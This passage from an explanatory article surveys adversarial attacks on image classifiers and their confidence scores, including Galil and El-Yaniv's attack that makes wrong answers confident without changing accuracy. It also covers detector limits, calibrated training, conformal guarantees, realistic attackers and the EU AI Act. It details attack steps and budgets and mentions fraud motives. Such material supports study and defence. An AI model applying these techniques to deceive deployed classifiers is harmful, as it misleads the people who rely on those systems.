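The search covers far too many pictures to run in practice, but Tramèr uses the theorem to test whether a claim is plausible. The results reported for one published detector implied 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2.9. By the theorem, that would give a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy for perturbations up to 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr compared it with had 30% at that length. Results for 12 of the 14 detectors he examined implied a breakthrough of this kind, though none of their papers mentioned one. Most of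 the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

The theorem doesn't prove those claims false, because unlimited computation when classifying an input might conceivably make a classifier much more robust. Tramèr thought this unlikely, since lack of data seemed to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computation did.

The proof also works in the other direction. A system can use a robust classifier and refuse to answer whenever any picture within ε/2 of the input would get a different label. If the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% at eight brightness levels is accurate, a slow detector could reach the same figure at sixteen levels, though it would refuse or mislabel up to 26% of unaltered pictures. The option to refuse therefore about doubles the size of the change a system can withstand. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this well. One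 certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at four levels, and a certified detector had 37% at eight. The argument applies only to distances that obey the inequality above, so it doesn't cover stickers and other patches when they are measured by area, as they usually are.

### Attacking the confidence and leaving the label

An attacker can also ruin selective prediction without changing any predicted label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lowered a network's confidence in its right answers and raised it in its wrong ones, which someone monitoring only accuracy would not notice.

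The attack takes one gradient-sign step, in the direction that lowers the network's confidence if it labels the picture correctly and raises it if not. If the step changes the label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. The attack usually needs a smaller perturbation than an ordinary one because it doesn't have to move the picture across the decision boundary.

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked EfficientNetB0, which labelled 77.67% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures correctly. They had white-box access to the network and changed each pixel by at most about 1.3 brightness levels. Accuracy stayed at exactly 77.67%, but nearly all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were now wrong. The error rate among pictures whose confidence met the cut-off for acceptance, averaged over every possible cut-off, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%.

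A system using the threshold rule would act on its mistakes and send its correct answers to people for checking, which would increase both the harm from errors and people's workload.

The other results were less extreme:

| Target | Attacker's access | Budget, in brightness levels | Average error rate among accepted pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNetB0 | Full | 0.13 | 6.9% → 29.2% |
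| EfficientNetB0 | Predicted labels only; ten ResNet-50s as substitutes | 1.3 | 6.9% → 18.5% |
| EfficientNetB0 | Predicted labels only; ten ResNet-50s as substitutes | 13 | 6.9% → 30.1% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | Substitutes of other designs | 1.3 | 6.4% → 18.2% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | Substitutes of the same design | 1.3 | 6.4% → 27.9% |

Ensembles resisted the attack better than single networks, but neither they nor SelectiveNet, a design that learns during training when to refuse, solved the problem. With full access and a budget of 1.3 levels, the attack raised one SelectiveNet's error rate on accepted CIFAR-10 pictures from 0.67% to 8.29%. Galil and El-Yaniv also found that standard adversarial training gave little protection.

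An important limitation of the attack is that the attacker has to know the true labels to decide which way to push the confidence. Another accurate classifier could supply most of them, but the attacker would push the confidence the wrong way wherever both classifiers make the same mistake. The smallest perturbations are also somewhat artificial, because a change of 0.13 levels would mostly vanish if someone saved the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file. Some attackers don't need true labels, though. A person who wants an automated lender to approve bad loans can raise its confidence in every approval, and someone committing fraud with medical images could do the same for a profitable diagnosis.

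### Training for low confidence under attack

Instead of training networks to stay confident in the right label of an altered picture, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained them to become less confident as the perturbation grew, so that a cut-off could reject the altered pictures. The target for each altered picture mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

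$$\lambda \cdot (\text{correct label}) + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\Big(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)\right)^{10}$$

For an unaltered picture, λ is 1 and the target is full confidence in the right label. With ten classes, the target for the right class falls to 41% when the perturbation is a tenth of the budget, and to almost 10% when it is half the budget. The network should then keep giving all classes similar probabilities for perturbations larger than the budget, which it wasn't trained on. Similar probabilities are easier to extend sensibly than high confidence in one class, because that confidence can't remain right for perturbations in every direction.

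The researchers set the cut-off so that each network would reject at most 1% of the unaltered pictures it labelled correctly. They then ran up to seven kinds of attack, some of which directly maximised confidence in a wrong label, and kept the most confident result for each picture. The table gives error rates among accepted CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Change to the pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Low-confidence training |
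| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Maximum change of about 8 levels, as in training | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Maximum change of about 15 levels | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean length up to 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Any change to a border 3 pixels wide | 96.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
| Blur, noise and other corruptions | 12.3% | 16.2% | 8.5% |

This method is better than standard adversarial training for someone who can accept handovers. It doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, it helps with everyday corruption, and it works much better against kinds of attack that weren't in the training. It also rejected every picture of static that an attacker had altered to raise the confidence, while the adversarially trained network accepted 75% of them. But its error rate under the attack used in training was 68.4%, which is not safe. A larger network with a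 different form of adversarial training had an error rate of 43.5% in the same test, though it did worse against the Euclidean attack.

The measured error rate also depended heavily on how thoroughly the classifier was tested. On photographs of house numbers, the most successful single run of an attack produced an error rate of 23.6%. Counting every image misclassified in at least one of the 84 runs raised the rate to 39.1%, and the true rate may be higher.

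### What a statistical guarantee covers

A designer who can't rely on the raw confidence can instead look for a cut-off with a guarantee. Gogulapati set aside up to 1,000 labelled pictures for calibration and counted the classifier's mistakes above each of several cut-offs chosen in advance. One cut-off, based on entropy, accepted 846 of the pictures, of which 15, or 1.8%, were misclassified. An exact formula for proportions gave an upper limit of 4.03% for the true error rate. The 95% confidence level applied to the limits for all 315 combinations of method, cut-off and sample size at once. On the test pictures, this cut-off accepted 84.82%, and 2.05% of those accepted were misclassified.

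Such guarantees are harder to obtain from small samples. With 250 calibration pictures, the best cut-off that could guarantee an error rate below 5% accepted only 70.84% of the test pictures, and no cut-off based on feature distance could guarantee that rate. The threshold rule with costs of 1,000 and 10 suggests a much stricter limit of 1%. Guaranteeing that limit with Gogulapati's method would take about 870 accepted calibration pictures, all classified correctly. If the designer committed to one cut-off in advance, about 300 would be enough.

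Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives each picture a set of labels instead of one. For each of $n$ calibration pictures, the usual version for classifiers computes a score of 1 minus the softmax value of the correct label. To include the right label 99% of the time, it sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets $q$ to the score in position $0.99(n+1)$, rounded up, which is the 991st if there are 1,000 pictures. A new picture then gets every label whose score is at most $q$. If $q$ is 0.9, it gets every label with a softmax value of at least 10%.

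The cat picture from the first section, with 84% for "cat", 11% for "dog" and 4% for "fox", would get the set {cat, dog}. A cautious system would act only when the set has one label, so it would hand this picture over. For the altered panda, the set would contain only "gibbon", so the system would act on that label.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration pictures and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This holds, for example, when they all come at random from the same source. The guarantee requires no assumption about the network, and a badly calibrated network produces larger prediction sets. But fog, a new scanner or an attacker breaks exchangeability.

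Even when the assumption holds, the 99% is an average over all pictures, and a system that acts only on single labels may have an error rate higher than 1%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures get a single label and the right label is missing for 10 of the 1,000. All 10 could be among those 100, and the system would then be wrong on 10% of the pictures it acts on. Gogulapati's method avoids this by bounding the error rate among accepted pictures, but it also requires the calibration pictures and the new ones to come independently from the same source.

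Conformal prediction can be extended to attacks within a fixed budget. If no allowed perturbation can raise the right label's score by more than Δ, the system can include every label with a score up to $q + \Delta$. In 99% of cases, the right label had a score of at most $q$ before the attack, so the larger set still contains it. Gendler and colleagues used randomized smoothing to obtain such a limit on the score increase in 2022. The larger sets lead to more handovers, and the guarantee still doesn't cover fog or a new scanner.

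### Would a real attacker bother?

The urgency of this problem depends partly on whether the wrong answers come from accidents or from attackers. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, focused on accidents and listed security as a separate but related topic. They named distribution shift as one of five practical research problems. They wanted a system to often perform well under new conditions and to recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

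The strongest argument for treating confident errors as a safety problem is that they disable the safeguards meant to catch them, even when there is no attacker. A classifier may be so sure of a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the scan for a doctor. An automated controller may overload a power grid because it confidently misjudges how much electricity a region needs. A safety check that is itself a trained network, such as one that decides whether a vehicle's path is clear, can fail in the same way.

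Evidence from medical imaging suggests that a classifier's performance can fall without any obvious change in the images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. It ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two systems, compared with 82% at a third. They didn't test whether the network's confidence also fell, but a threshold chosen at the first two systems could be wrong at the third.

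OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) argued for studying deliberate attacks, such as using stickers or paint to make an autonomous vehicle read a stop sign as a "yield" sign. The article also described adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could address in the short term. Much discussion of AI safety concerned future systems more intelligent than people, while adversarial examples showed that simple existing systems already behaved in ways their designers hadn't intended. The argument for using them as a measurable test case still seems good, but the expectation of quick progress looks optimistic. Almost ten years later, the best CIFAR-10 classifier still misclassifies a quarter of the images under a standard attack.

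In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most research on defences addressed a kind of attacker who hardly exists. In the standard problem, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to make an undetectable change.

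Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Wind also knocks signs down, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines has little use for a subtly altered licence plate, because a person reviewing the photograph could still read it.

Real attackers often make changes that anyone can see. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers design pictures from scratch. A defence against small changes may do little to stop such people. To show this, Gilmer and colleagues tested the adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks that kept within the size of change it was trained to resist. When they allowed any change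 to the background that left the digit readable, the network got every picture wrong. Drawing a line across the digit also worked, typically after six attempts, without any knowledge of the network.

They added that adversarial training can make a system easier to attack. If it raises the error rate on ordinary pictures, an attacker who submits such pictures until one is misclassified will succeed sooner.

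Ian Goodfellow, who worked on both the OpenAI article and this paper, took a different view in a separate passage of the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The right balance between ordinary and robust accuracy depends on how often attackers appear. If they alter a share $a$ of the pictures, a robust network makes fewer mistakes overall when

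$$a \times (\text{accuracy gained under attack}) > (1-a) \times (\text{accuracy lost on ordinary pictures})$$

For one robust network of the time, the break-even share was 7.1%. The same calculation with RobustBench's figures for the current CIFAR-10 record network and an ordinary WideResNet gives about 1.5%, because the robust network loses only 1.1 points of clean accuracy. A more accurate ordinary network would raise the break-even share. The calculation also assumes that attackers stay within the budget, which Gilmer and colleagues doubted.

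Medical fraud is a more plausible motive for an attack than the stop sign example. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, pointed out that doctors and companies already manipulate billing to get more money from insurers. If an insurer uses a classifier to approve claims, a provider could gain by altering a scan so that the classifier finds a disease. The scan would still have to look normal to an auditor, so making the change subtle has some value. But a fraudster might find it simpler to submit another patient's scan.

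The evidence so far supports Gilmer and colleagues on the stop sign, since printed attacks mostly failed against commercial cars. But their criticism offers little reassurance, because attackers who can make large, visible changes have more options than those in the standard tests. It also doesn't weaken the argument of Amodei and colleagues. For most systems that act on a confidence score, ordinary changes in the pictures are a more frequent danger than attacks, and a good score under small attacks is little evidence that a system can handle those changes safely.

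### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws to mention adversarial examples by name, in Article 15. The article requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured it. Where appropriate, they must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

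The article doesn't set a perturbation budget, a norm or a minimum robust accuracy, so providers and regulators will have to rely on technical standards and their own judgement. It also doesn't explicitly require calibrated confidence. It does require systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and it names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. These tasks are harder when the system's confidence score stays high on wrong answers.

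These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the act lists directly, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. The act as adopted in 2024 included medical devices in that product group but left cars mainly to separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply directly to the software a car uses to read stop signs.
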